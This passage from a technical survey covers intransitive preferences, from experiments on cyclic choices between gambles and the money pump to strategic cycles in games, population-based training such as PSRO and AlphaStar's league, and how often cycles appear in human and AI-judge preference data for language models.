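Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, applied the approach to a brain-imaging study by Kalenscher and colleagues. The 30 participants had each made 200 choices between gambles, and Kalenscher's team had classified 18 of them as intransitive using their own index. Brown and colleagues instead compared several statistical models for each person. The random preference model fitted best for six people, a single ranking with occasional errors fitted best for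 eight, and a model that allowed cycles fitted best for seven. The evidence was too weak to classify the other nine. Seven is far fewer than 18, but it is still a third of the 21 people they could classify.

Other studies have tested for the mechanisms directly. Schmidt and Stolpe asked 98 students to compare health outcomes described by risk of immediate death, remaining years of life, and days per week with migraine. They chose the figures so that counting attributes would give a cycle. Only one student showed that cycle in the first set of three outcomes and two did in the second, fewer than showed the reverse. Birnbaum (2010) tested predictions of threshold rules for gambles and found that few people's choices fitted any of them.

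Butler and Pogrebna suspected that earlier researchers had mostly used the wrong options. They designed ten sets of three gambles inspired by the dice paradox, plus a control set, and had 100 students choose between every pair within each set twice. On average, 26.5 percent of the choice patterns in the ten sets were cyclic, compared with 6 percent in the control set. In the most extreme set, the options were an equal chance of £15, £15 or £3, a certain £10, and an equal chance of £27, £5 or £5. In the first round, 59 of the 100 students formed a cycle among these options.

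Wavering between rankings can't explain so many. If a person draws a new ranking independently for each choice, and the three links have probabilities p, q and r, they form a cycle in one direction or the other with probability

pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r)

Because p + q + r must lie between 1 and 2, the chance of a cycle is never more than 1/3. A group of 100 such people should therefore produce at most about 33 cycles.

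The students also ranked all three gambles together. Someone who wavers between rankings can't put Y first more often than they choose Y over Z, because every ranking with Y first also has Y above Z. In the extreme set, the students chose Y over Z in 35.5 percent of pairwise choices but put Y first 48.5 percent of the time. This counts against a fixed mix of rankings, but people might still rank consistently when they see three options, using different rankings from those behind their pairwise choices.

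Errors are a more serious alternative explanation for cycles. Suppose someone always chooses X over Y and Y over Z, but finds X against Z so difficult that they toss a coin. Their choices will form a cycle half the time, even if their underlying ranking is consistent. In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) therefore estimated a separate error rate for each pair, using repeated questions. If preferences are stable and errors are independent, someone who errs with probability e will answer the same question differently the second time with probability 2e(1 − e). The model uses the frequency of these conflicting answers to estimate e, and then how many people truly have each pattern of preferences.

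Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, with estimated shares of 51, 34 and 38 percent, compared with an average of 18 percent over all sets. The 51 percent figure, for the extreme set, is the least secure because the model fitted those data poorly, whereas it fitted the other two sets well. Between the first and second rounds, 33 students switched from the extreme set's main cycle to another pattern, while only 13 switched to it. The students had ranked the gambles between the rounds, which Birnbaum notes may have affected their preferences.

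The cycles mostly ran in the direction that regret theory predicts, the opposite of what choosing the likelier winner would produce. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepted this and said that he and Pogrebna had not committed to a direction. Their study is therefore much stronger evidence for individual cycles than for the dice paradox as the explanation for them.

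This evidence contradicts the strongest skeptical claim, that apparent cycles are always noise or wavering. But the clearest cases come from gambles that researchers designed to produce cycles, and modest changes to the gambles can remove most of the effect. When Butler and Pogrebna swapped the lowest payoffs of X and Z in the extreme set and raised Z's top prize to £30, the number of cyclic patterns over both rounds fell from 119 out of 200 to 42. The 18 percent estimate for these gambles therefore can't be assumed to hold for people comparing two answers to a question.

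### Error, changing state, or preference

Even a stable cycle might be a mistake the person would want to correct. In Tversky's experiment on choices between college applicants, none of the participants had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and a few emphatically denied it. When Tversky showed one of them the cycles, the participant said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But after hearing the threshold rule, the same person called it a reasonable way to choose. People can endorse a rule and still reject the cycles it produces, so asking them may not establish whether a cycle is a mistake.

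Some researchers treat cycles as a defect in the data. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) builds rankings from pairwise choices and proposes the share of intransitive triples as a measure of a ranking's quality. The researchers expected more intransitive triples among options that participants find similarly pleasant. The measure is sensible if cycles come from near-indifference, but it would penalize a person who applied a threshold rule perfectly.

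The classic argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and currently has C. They pay a cent to exchange C for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. They now have C again but are three cents poorer, and a trader could repeat this indefinitely.

One reply is that a person who knows which offers are coming won't make all the trades. They can see that once they have A, they will exchange it for C, so accepting A means ending up with C. They prefer B to C, so they keep B and pay only once.

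Even a person who plans ahead can lose money under a different sequence of offers. Suppose they can buy B for a cent. If they decline, they can have C for free, and if they decline that too, they can take either A or B for free. At the last step they would choose A over B. At the step before, they would therefore take C, because they prefer it to A. Declining the first offer leads to C, and they prefer B to C even at the price of a cent, so they buy B, although they could have had it for free by declining both offers.

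A defender of cyclic preferences can respond that the person should treat the whole sequence as one choice from three options, which pairwise preferences need not determine. Sulis and Khan (2023), in *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, give the example of someone who likes rich ice cream but suffers from acid reflux. This person chooses the tastier of two flavours unless it carries a much higher risk of reflux, which produces a cycle of four flavours from double-fudge chocolate down to pistachio. They choose chocolate as a compromise when offered double-fudge chocolate, chocolate and pistachio together, although they would pick double-fudge over chocolate if offered only those two. Sulis and Khan consider this reasonable given the person's tolerances. The response works only if the person can stick to a plan, because the trader still profits if they reconsider at every step.

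The money pump objection has less force for annotators, because they label pairs of responses and do not pay for trades. Their pairwise choices may not reveal which response they would pick from the full set, which is a more practical problem. When students in Butler and Pogrebna's study chose the riskiest gamble over the certain sum in a pairwise choice, they kept that order only 47 percent of the time when ranking all three options. By comparison, they gave the same answer 68 percent of the time when they repeated a pairwise choice.

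Butler defends some cycles on different grounds. If a person's goal is to earn more than the alternative would, following the cycle serves that goal, and insisting on transitivity leads to a worse choice in one of the pairs. This is correct for the investor who earns a bonus for outperforming one rival portfolio. But if the bonus goes only to whoever picks the best of the three portfolios, the cycle no longer matters. A has the highest return with probability 4/9, C with 3/9 and B with 2/9, so the investor should choose A. The cycle arises from the terms of the bonus, which make each portfolio's value depend on its rival, as in a competitive game.

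## Cycles among strategies, and why game-playing systems train against populations

In a competitive game, how well a strategy does depends on the strategies others use. A strategic cycle is a set of strategies in which each beats the next by exploiting its pattern of play, and the last beats the first.

Colonel Blotto, a game that researchers often use to model elections, has many such cycles. Suppose two players each divide 10 coins among three areas without seeing the other's choice. Whoever puts more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game.

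- 5, 4, 1 beats 4, 1, 5 by winning the first and second areas.
- 4, 1, 5 beats 1, 5, 4 by winning the first and third.
- 1, 5, 4 beats 5, 4, 1 by winning the second and third.

In each pairing, the winning allocation gives up the area where its opponent is strongest and takes the other two. The areas act like Condorcet's three voters, with two of the three favoring the winner each time. But under the rules, taking two areas guarantees a win, so the cycle is stronger than any that pooled rankings can produce. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) note in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that strategic cycles often arise when players move simultaneously or can't see everything, as in rock-paper-scissors, poker and the video game StarCraft.

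### Why training against the latest opponent can go in circles

In the simplest form of self-play, developers train a program to beat its latest version, then repeat with the result. In rock-paper-scissors this goes as follows:

1. The first version always plays rock.
2. Paper beats rock, so the second version always plays paper.
3. Scissors beats paper, so the third version always plays scissors.
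4. Rock beats scissors, so the fourth version is identical to the first.

Three rounds of training have produced no improvement, and the fourth version would lose every game to the second. The training record still looks perfect because each version wins all its games against the one before it.

Smaller steps don't stop the cycling. While a program plays mostly rock, training makes paper more likely, and once it plays mostly paper, training makes scissors more likely. In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network this way and found that it cycled through the strategies indefinitely.

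Balduzzi and colleagues explain that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that a version that beats its predecessor should also beat all the earlier ones. When this holds, self-play works better than training against a fixed opponent. Under the Elo rating system for chess, which uses the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model, a program much stronger than its opponent wins nearly every game. Small changes in its play then hardly affect the results, so it has little to learn from. Self-play avoids this because the opponent improves at the same pace.

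### Splitting a game into transitive and cyclic parts

Most games reward skill and also contain cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric game in which one player's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. To apply this to win rates, let m(v, w) be the margin of strategy v over w, calculated from wins instead of preferences. A game is transitive in their sense if each strategy has a rating f such that

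m(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

and cyclic if every strategy's average margin is zero, so that its wins and losses cancel out.

A game can be split into transitive and cyclic parts by rating each strategy on its average margin (win rate minus loss rate) against a chosen distribution of opponents. Differences in rating make up the transitive part, and the rest is cyclic. Suppose X beats Y 90 percent of the time, Y beats Z 90 percent, and Z beats X 60 percent. If all three are equally common and each strategy ties against itself, X's rating is (0 + 0.8 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2, Y's is 0, and Z's is −0.2.

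| Link | Margin | Difference in rating | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Y over Z | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Z over X | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

X has the highest rating but loses to Z, the lowest-rated, because the cyclic part outweighs the difference between them.

Results can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. If X instead beat Z 70 percent of the time, X would beat both others, but the cyclic part would still be 0.4 on each link. Even results that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly have a small cyclic part when we measure them by margins, because the model's scores add up on the log-odds scale. Balduzzi and colleagues allow either scale, and this small cyclic part disappears when we use log odds.

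The ratings also depend on the mix of opponents. If half the opponents play Z, a quarter play X and a quarter play Y, then Y's rating rises to 0.2 and X's falls to 0.1, even though the results between each pair of strategies are unchanged. In a game with cycles, the strategy that is strongest on average can change with the population.

### The spinning-top account

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that in games people enjoy, the two parts fit together in the shape of a spinning top. The top's height represents skill, and its width represents the number of strategies that form cycles at each skill level. It is widest in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another. It narrows towards the strongest strategies and towards the bottom, where few strategies lose to everything.

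The main theorem in "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" shows how many cycles a game can contain. A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through their moves while both a win and a loss remain possible. For any table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down), such a game contains strategies with exactly those results.

The proof constructs the strategies, each of which has a number. Each strategy encodes its number in its opening moves and reads the opponent's number from the opponent's opening moves. Both then look up the pair of numbers in the table and play to produce the result listed there. If the table describes one long cycle, the strategies form that cycle.

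Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative. Since 2^5.58 is about 47.8, any table of results among 47 strategies is possible, including a cycle through all 47. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues give each player half the board, or 180 points, and let them signal through the order in which they place stones there. This order can carry at least 1,000 bits, and either player can still win or lose afterwards because players may resign. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

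These strategies are very artificial, because they lose on purpose whenever the table requires it. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people would be unlikely to play them, and that the theorem doesn't establish the spinning-top shape. Their evidence for the shape comes from nine games, all of which showed it. For eight board games, they generated about 1,000 programs per game by varying how far ahead a program searched and its random choices, then recorded the results of matches between them. But they had added programs that try to lose, because they wanted to find the lower half of the shape. The ninth dataset, from StarCraft II, came from a single training run, and they acknowledge that its shape may reflect that run more than the game.

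One-step games, in which each player moves once, score zero bits because the only move settles the result and leaves no earlier move for signalling. The theorem then guarantees a table for just 2⁰ = 1 strategy, but this is a minimum. Rock-paper-scissors scores zero and consists entirely of a cycle, and Colonel Blotto also has only one move per player. A score of zero is therefore no reason to expect a game without cycles. This matters for the preference game because its players also move only once.

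#### How large a population needs to be

The spinning-top account also explains why training against several opponents can help. Suppose we add a fourth sign to rock-paper-scissors that beats the other three. A program that only has to beat its latest version may never find this sign, because paper is enough to beat rock, scissors to beat paper, and rock to beat scissors. If the program has to beat all three at once, only the fourth sign works.

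Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version for games whose strategies divide into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one and cycles occur only within layers. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces a member with a strategy that beats all current members. The new strategy can't come from a layer below the strongest member's, since it would lose to that member. It can come from the same layer only while the population doesn't include every strategy in that layer. A population as large as the widest layer therefore guarantees progress, and a smaller one does too if training starts above the widest layer, where the layers are narrower.

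Real games don't divide so neatly, so the researchers group strategies using equilibria. They find the equilibrium of the whole game, put every strategy played in it into the first cluster, remove those strategies, and repeat with the rest. If the population contains a complete cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a stronger cluster.

They used the results they had collected to test the effect of population size. Starting with the weakest strategies, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the best strategies in almost all the real games.

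In the Disc game, no population size stopped the cycling. Each strategy is a point in a disc and beats all the points less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so no strategy is stronger overall. A larger population helps training escape a cycle only if something better exists outside it. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that even then, developers have no simple way to find the width of the widest layer without searching the entire game.

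### Fictitious play and policy-space response oracles

In a purely cyclic game, the goal has to be a mixture of strategies that nobody can exploit. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) describes self-play methods by two choices: which versions of the program enter the pool of possible opponents, and which of those it trains against. For example, the system that reached superhuman level at the team game Dota 2 played 80 percent of its games against its latest version and 20 percent against earlier ones. Hernandez and colleagues found that several kinds of self-play cycled on a simple test game, so keeping old versions does not guarantee that training avoids cycles.

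Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, adds every new strategy to the population and trains the next one against all of them in equal proportion. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the learner starts with rock and switches whenever two replies are equally good. It plays rock once, paper twice and scissors three times, then keeps cycling through the moves, playing each three times in a row. After 300 rounds, the population contains 100 copies of rock, 101 of paper and 99 of scissors. Against an opponent drawn at random from it, the probability that the best reply wins is only 1/300 higher than the probability that it loses.

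The output is the whole population, because the latest strategy still always plays paper and loses every game to scissors. A player draws a strategy at random from the population before each game.

Training against only the latest version also produces equal numbers of each sign over time, so its history would work just as well here, but only because every win counts the same. If a win with rock counts double, the equilibrium becomes one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. The best replies to the latest version don't change, so the history still contains a third of each, and an opponent who always plays rock against that mix gains a third of a point per game on average. Fictitious play converges to the new equilibrium, as it does in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

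Complex games have too many strategies for anyone to find exact best replies. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which train approximate replies with reinforcement learning. PSRO repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the population against each other and record the average results in a table.
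2. Use the table to choose a distribution over the population.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that distribution.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

The distribution chosen in the second step determines the method. If it always picks the newest policy, PSRO trains against the latest version. If it weights every policy equally, PSRO becomes fictitious play, and if it is the equilibrium of the population's table, PSRO becomes an older algorithm called double oracle. The table is a small game that stands in for the full one, and the final output is usually an equilibrium of that small game.

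Suppose PSRO trains each new reply against the equilibrium of its population, and starts with rock. The first reply is paper. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next reply is scissors. So far, PSRO has done the same as training against the latest version. But with all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, no reply can beat it, and training stops. Lanctot and colleagues use this game as an example of the worst case for double oracle, which may have to find every strategy before it reaches the equilibrium.

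In *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure a population by its least exploitable mixture, the one that loses least to its best opponent. In a finite game, this loss never increases as PSRO adds policies, and eventually reaches zero. The proof assumes exact best replies, but developers of real systems can only approximate them. Liu, Marris and colleagues point out that developers often stop training a reply too early, and that each new policy may have to relearn basic skills. Researchers are still trying to reduce the training required, as in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

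Balduzzi and colleagues compared several of these methods on Colonel Blotto and a related game, Differentiable Lotto. The final agent from self-play did worst, while training against the equilibrium and training against the whole population in equal proportion did about equally well. This comparison put self-play at a disadvantage because it produced one agent while the others produced populations. When the researchers kept every agent from self-play, the resulting population still did worst at Lotto, though by less, and slightly outperformed both equilibrium and whole-population training at Blotto. Some of the other methods' advantage therefore came from keeping old strategies, regardless of how the researchers chose training opponents.

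The best method in their experiments trained each agent in the equilibrium only against the agents it already beat or tied. This encourages specialists, which are useful for exploiting weak opponents. But Yao and colleagues prove that a population can become more diverse by this kind of measure without becoming harder to exploit. They also note that the training method may never find the equilibrium.

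### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its system for StarCraft II, with the best-known population method. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. Each player chooses one of three races with different units and abilities. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained 12 agents together in what they called a league.

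| Agents | Number | Opponents during training |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3, one per race | Past players, especially those that often beat them, and current main agents |
| Main exploiters | 3, one per race | Current main agents |
| League exploiters | 6, two per race | Past players |

All 12 agents started from a policy that imitated human games, and training penalized them for departing from it, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. From time to time, the researchers added a frozen copy of each agent to the league. The main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and the league exploiters to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation policy, which encouraged new lines of attack. After 44 days, the league contained almost 900 players.

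Unlike PSRO, the league did not output a mixture over its population. The researchers entered the three main agents in online matches, where each reached Grandmaster, the top rank. DeepMind (2019) reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players.

The researchers also compared training methods in a simplified version of the game. An agent that trained only against its latest version reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of one that also trained against past players. But it forgot more about how to beat its earlier versions. Its worst win rate against any one of them averaged 46 percent, compared with about 70 percent for methods that included past players. Training against past players therefore improved AlphaStar's reliability more than its average strength. In a separate comparison, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from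 1,540 to 1,824.

Even the online results don't test the whole case for the league. AlphaStar played under an anonymous account, so opponents couldn't study it and return with a counter-strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches don't measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play.

### What justifies these methods

Competitive games have four features that together justify aiming for an equilibrium and using a population to find it.

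A player who mixes rock, paper and scissors equally gives up a sure win against an opponent who always plays rock. This equilibrium strategy is still worth playing when opponents can look for weaknesses and adapt.

In a StarCraft match, the payoffs belong to the players. Their goal is to win, so a player whose strategy loses to a counter-strategy is worse off. If the players were only a device for choosing something on behalf of other people, a loss between them would matter only if it made those people worse off. Which case preference data falls under depends on who the players are.

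Players need to randomize in rock-paper-scissors and much of StarCraft because moves are hidden or simultaneous. If an opponent could see each move before replying, mixing rock, paper and scissors would give no protection. In games such as tic-tac-toe, where both players see the whole board and take turns, there is always a fixed strategy that can't be exploited, even though the weaker strategies form long cycles.

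A computer can find the equilibrium of a game with a small table of strategies by linear programming, without self-play. But even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, and AlphaStar chooses from about 10^26 possible actions at each step. No one can write out the full table for such games, so developers need a way to discover strong opponents. The size of these games is a reason to search with a population, but it doesn't make the equilibrium the right goal. The right goal depends on the players and what they stand to lose.

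## Cycles in feedback data on language models: how many, and from what source

Both groups and single annotators can have cyclic preferences, but the case for treating preferences as a game also depends on how often cycles occur in the comparisons that developers collect. One can check whether the pairwise labels for three responses to a prompt form a loop, but people with perfectly transitive preferences also produce loops, because each label records a single noisy choice.

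### How many cycles noise produces

Suppose annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and they prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.60 each. In this model the odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of A over C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 0.69. With one label per pair, the labels form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31, or about 11 percent. The reverse cycle has probability 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69, also about 11 percent. So 22 percent of such triples look cyclic, although the underlying preferences contain no cycle. If annotators are indifferent among the three responses, each label is equally likely to go either way, and 25 percent of triples look cyclic.

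| P(A over B) and P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 25.0% |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 22.2% |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 15.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.0% |

The raw cycle rate depends heavily on how similar the responses are. Annotators will produce many more cycles when they compare polished answers from the same model than when they compare good answers with bad ones, even if they are equally careful in both tasks.

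The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. When noise produces the cycles, each direction appears 11 percent of the time, because under Bradley-Terry the odds around any loop multiply to 1. In the 40/35/25 population, with a new annotator for each label, the labels form the majority cycle 29 percent of the time and its reverse only 3.5 percent. The total of about 33 percent is not far above the 22 percent from noise, but one direction is eight times as common as the other. Researchers can detect this difference only if they collect many labels on the same three responses.

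### What a sound test needs

Repeated labels reduce the noise slowly. With the majority of 3 labels on each pair, the transitive annotators with links of 0.60 still produce a cycle 19 percent of the time. With 25 labels per pair the rate falls to about 4 percent, and with 101 it is below 0.1 percent.

Repeating a comparison reduces error only if the answers can vary. Researchers often use an AI judge, a language model that compares responses in place of a person, and run it at temperature 0, where it gives nearly the same answer every time, so repetition removes little error. Many AI judges also favour the response they see first. If the pairs appear as A then B, B then C, and C then A, a judge that always picks the first response produces a cycle on every triple. A sound test therefore shows each pair in both orders.

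Detecting a cycle among three items requires labels on all three pairs, which sparse datasets rarely provide. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes a collection of 4,030 jokes in which each joke appeared in only 14 pairs, with five people judging each pair. If the pairs were chosen at random, two jokes that had each been compared with a third would have been compared with each other only about 0.35 percent of the time, so having five labels per pair would do little to help find cycles.

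Researchers can separate pooled cycles from individual ones only if they also know who gave each label. If one person labels all three pairs, researchers can check for a cycle within that person's answers. If the person labels each pair twice, researchers can also estimate the person's error rate from the answers that conflict. Birnbaum used this method to separate true cycles from errors in choices between gambles. Neither check is possible when each person labels only one pair.

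### Measuring how much of a table is cyclic

Researchers can measure the size of the cyclic part of a preference table instead of counting cycles. The Hodge decomposition does this by splitting the table into differences in rating and a cyclic remainder, as Balduzzi and colleagues did for games. In the 40/35/25 population, the margins are 0.3 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C, and 0.2 for C over A, which sum to 1. Differences in rating cancel out around a loop, so the cyclic part accounts for the whole sum. Spread equally over the three links, it is 1/3 on each.

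| Link | Margin | Cyclic part | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.3 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| C over A | 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.13 |

The rating differences put B slightly above A, and A above C, even though a majority prefers A to B. The squared rating differences and the squared cyclic parts together add up to the sum of the squared margins, so we can express each part as a share of that total. The total is 0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.38, and the cyclic part contributes 3 × (1/3)², or 0.333, which is about 88 percent.

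A cyclic part of 1/3 is also the most that consistent annotators can produce. Their three probabilities sum to at most 2, so the three margins sum to at most 1.

Noise inflates this measure too. With one label per pair, every margin is 1 or −1, so the cyclic share of a triple can only be about 11 percent or 100 percent. More labels shrink the noise but don't change how it divides between the cyclic and non-cyclic parts. If annotators are indifferent among N responses, about (N − 2)/N of the squared total will be cyclic on average, which is about 33 percent for 3 responses and 96 percent for 50. A large cyclic share is therefore evidence of cycles only if the researchers also estimate its error.

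With n independent labels per pair, the sum of the three margins for the 40/35/25 population has a standard error of √(2.62/n). The true sum is 1, which is two standard errors above zero at about 10 labels per pair. No population whose members each have consistent preferences can produce a larger sum, so detecting a weaker pooled cycle takes more labels.

### AI judges comparing responses

Most published cycle rates for responses come from AI judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions that call for an explanation, asking each judge three times at temperature 0 and taking the majority answer. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used two Llama 3 models as judges of responses from UltraFeedback, a public feedback dataset, and varied the order of the responses.

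| Study | Judge | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |

We can't compare the two sets of figures directly. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable if one response wins both of its comparisons, because the third comparison then can't create a cycle. This suggests that they left such triples out, which would make their rates higher than rates over all triples. If only about a third of triples were testable, as would be the case for a judge with a consistent ranking, the three rates over all triples would be roughly 1.6, 4.4 and 5.7 percent. Tripathi and colleagues count a violation whenever a judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C.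 This definition would include ties between A and C, which break transitivity without forming a cycle.

A transitive Bradley-Terry chooser could produce each of the five rates with single labels if the links had probabilities between about 0.70 and 0.85. At temperature 0, the errors would mostly be fixed quirks of each comparison instead of random draws, but they could have the same effect. Jahan and colleagues also tested the effect of swapping the order of the two answers. Gemini's and Llama's agreement with human labels fell by about 2 percentage points, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. The two judges that were more sensitive to order also had more cycles, but three judges are too few to establish a connection.

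Tripathi and colleagues provide more evidence that these judges' comparisons are unstable. They constructed pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well and asked four Llama and Qwen models to judge them only on that. The models gave both responses the same score 85 to 93 percent of the time when scoring them separately, but declared a tie only 2 to 7 percent of the time when comparing them directly. Picking a winner between equal responses is the kind of arbitrary choice that most often leads to cycles.

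The researchers then took responses that had lost a comparison and rewrote them in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering tone. This reversed about 35 percent of the pairwise verdicts, but only 9 percent of those based on separate scores. A judge that goes by tone in some comparisons and by content in others could form stable cycles, much as May's students did when they compared marriage partners attribute by attribute. Sensitivity to tone could also just add error. The cycle rates alone don't distinguish these explanations.

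Some cycles may come from how researchers turn a judge's scores into preferences, even if the judge is perfectly stable. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies judges that score each response separately and give a probability to every possible score. If researchers prefer the response with the higher average score, cycles are impossible. If they instead draw a score at random for each response and prefer the response more likely to get the higher draw, cycles can arise, as with nontransitive dice.

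### Votes between models

Human votes also produce cycles when researchers add them up by model. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports a cycle in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two language models. On a task involving images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper describes such cycles as common in its datasets of model comparisons. But every one of those datasets also had a Condorcet winner, which was Gemini 2.5 Pro in the image task.

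A cycle among models does not imply a cycle among responses. Each model's win rate averages over many prompts as well as many voters. One model might be best at reading charts, another at identifying objects and a third at reading handwriting. Differences between types of prompt could then produce a cycle, as differences between voters do in Condorcet's example. A model is also a policy, and the example with the numbers 1 to 9 in Munos and colleagues showed that policies can form a cycle even when everyone agrees on the order of the responses.

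Researchers also can't look for cycles among the responses in these votes, because each vote compares only two responses to one prompt. The limit of 2 on the sum of the three probabilities doesn't apply either, because different users supply different prompts for each pair of models.

### AI systems as choosers

Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times, so they can test a single model more thoroughly than a single person. Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models (ones whose trained parameters are public) compare pairs of items from four sets of 50. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers asked about each of the 1,225 pairs in a set using four wordings and both orders, sampled several answers to each version, and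 labelled the options with random letters.

Their test uses strong stochastic transitivity to check whether a single ranking with noise could explain the choices. Under this condition, a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C must choose A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices.

1. For each item, calculate its Borda score, the average share of comparisons it wins against the other items, and order the items by it.
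2. For every triple in that order, measure how far the probability of choosing the top item over the bottom one falls short of the requirement, then average the shortfalls.
3. Fit a single rising curve that predicts each pair's probability from the gap between the two Borda scores.
4. Simulate 1,000 datasets from the curve, with as many labels as the real data, and compare their shortfalls with the real one.

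In nearly every combination of model and task, the observed shortfall was larger than noise around a single ranking would produce. The excess remained when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately. Some models' choices also formed cycles. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

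This is much stronger evidence than a raw count, but the statistic does not measure how often cycles occur, because choices can fail the requirement without forming a cycle. The test also assumes that the same curve applies to every pair. A chooser with a consistent ranking could fail the test if some items are harder to judge than others, because all comparisons with those items would be less reliable.

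With so many labels, even a small excess can be statistically significant. When the researchers held wording and order fixed, the typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for one model's comparisons of city populations to 9.2 points for another model's moral choices.

The factual tasks pose a more serious problem for reading these results as evidence about values. City populations have a correct order, so a model that breaks transitivity there is making mistakes. One DeepSeek model sometimes treated Denver, the 19th largest US city, as nearly the size of New York, and sometimes placed it 41st of 50. About 14 percent of the triples that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 6 percent. Persistent errors can therefore produce the same test result as conflicting values.

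#### Several rankings inside one chooser

Chawla and colleagues propose that each AI model contains several consistent rankings and draws one of them for each comparison. This resembles the random preference model of a person who wavers, and it would produce cycles just as a population of consistent annotators does. They fitted up to five sets of Bradley-Terry scores to each model's choices, each with a probability of choosing at random. In most cases the mixture predicted left-out pairs at least as well as a single set of scores, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

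The researchers also fitted the mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with dilemmas about self-driving cars. The largest component, with 59 percent of the weight, favors saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, favors saving doctors and executives, and a third has the remaining 15 percent. These components may well correspond to different people, while in an AI model they would all belong to one chooser. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the fit can't establish whether the disagreement is between choosers or within each one.

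Some results don't fit the explanation. On half-lives, the small model OLMo 3 7B needed only one set of scores, yet its excess shortfall was 7.7 percentage points, among the largest for any model and task. Gemma 4 31B also needed only one set on the moral dilemmas, where its excess was 3.3 points. The fitted mixture did not capture whatever caused these violations.

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a mixture from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent evidence for the mixture's components. They mention comparison on several attributes as another possible cause but don't test it against the mixture. One direct check would be whether any triple's sum around the loop clearly exceeds 2, which would rule out any mixture of consistent rankings.

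#### Cycles and capability

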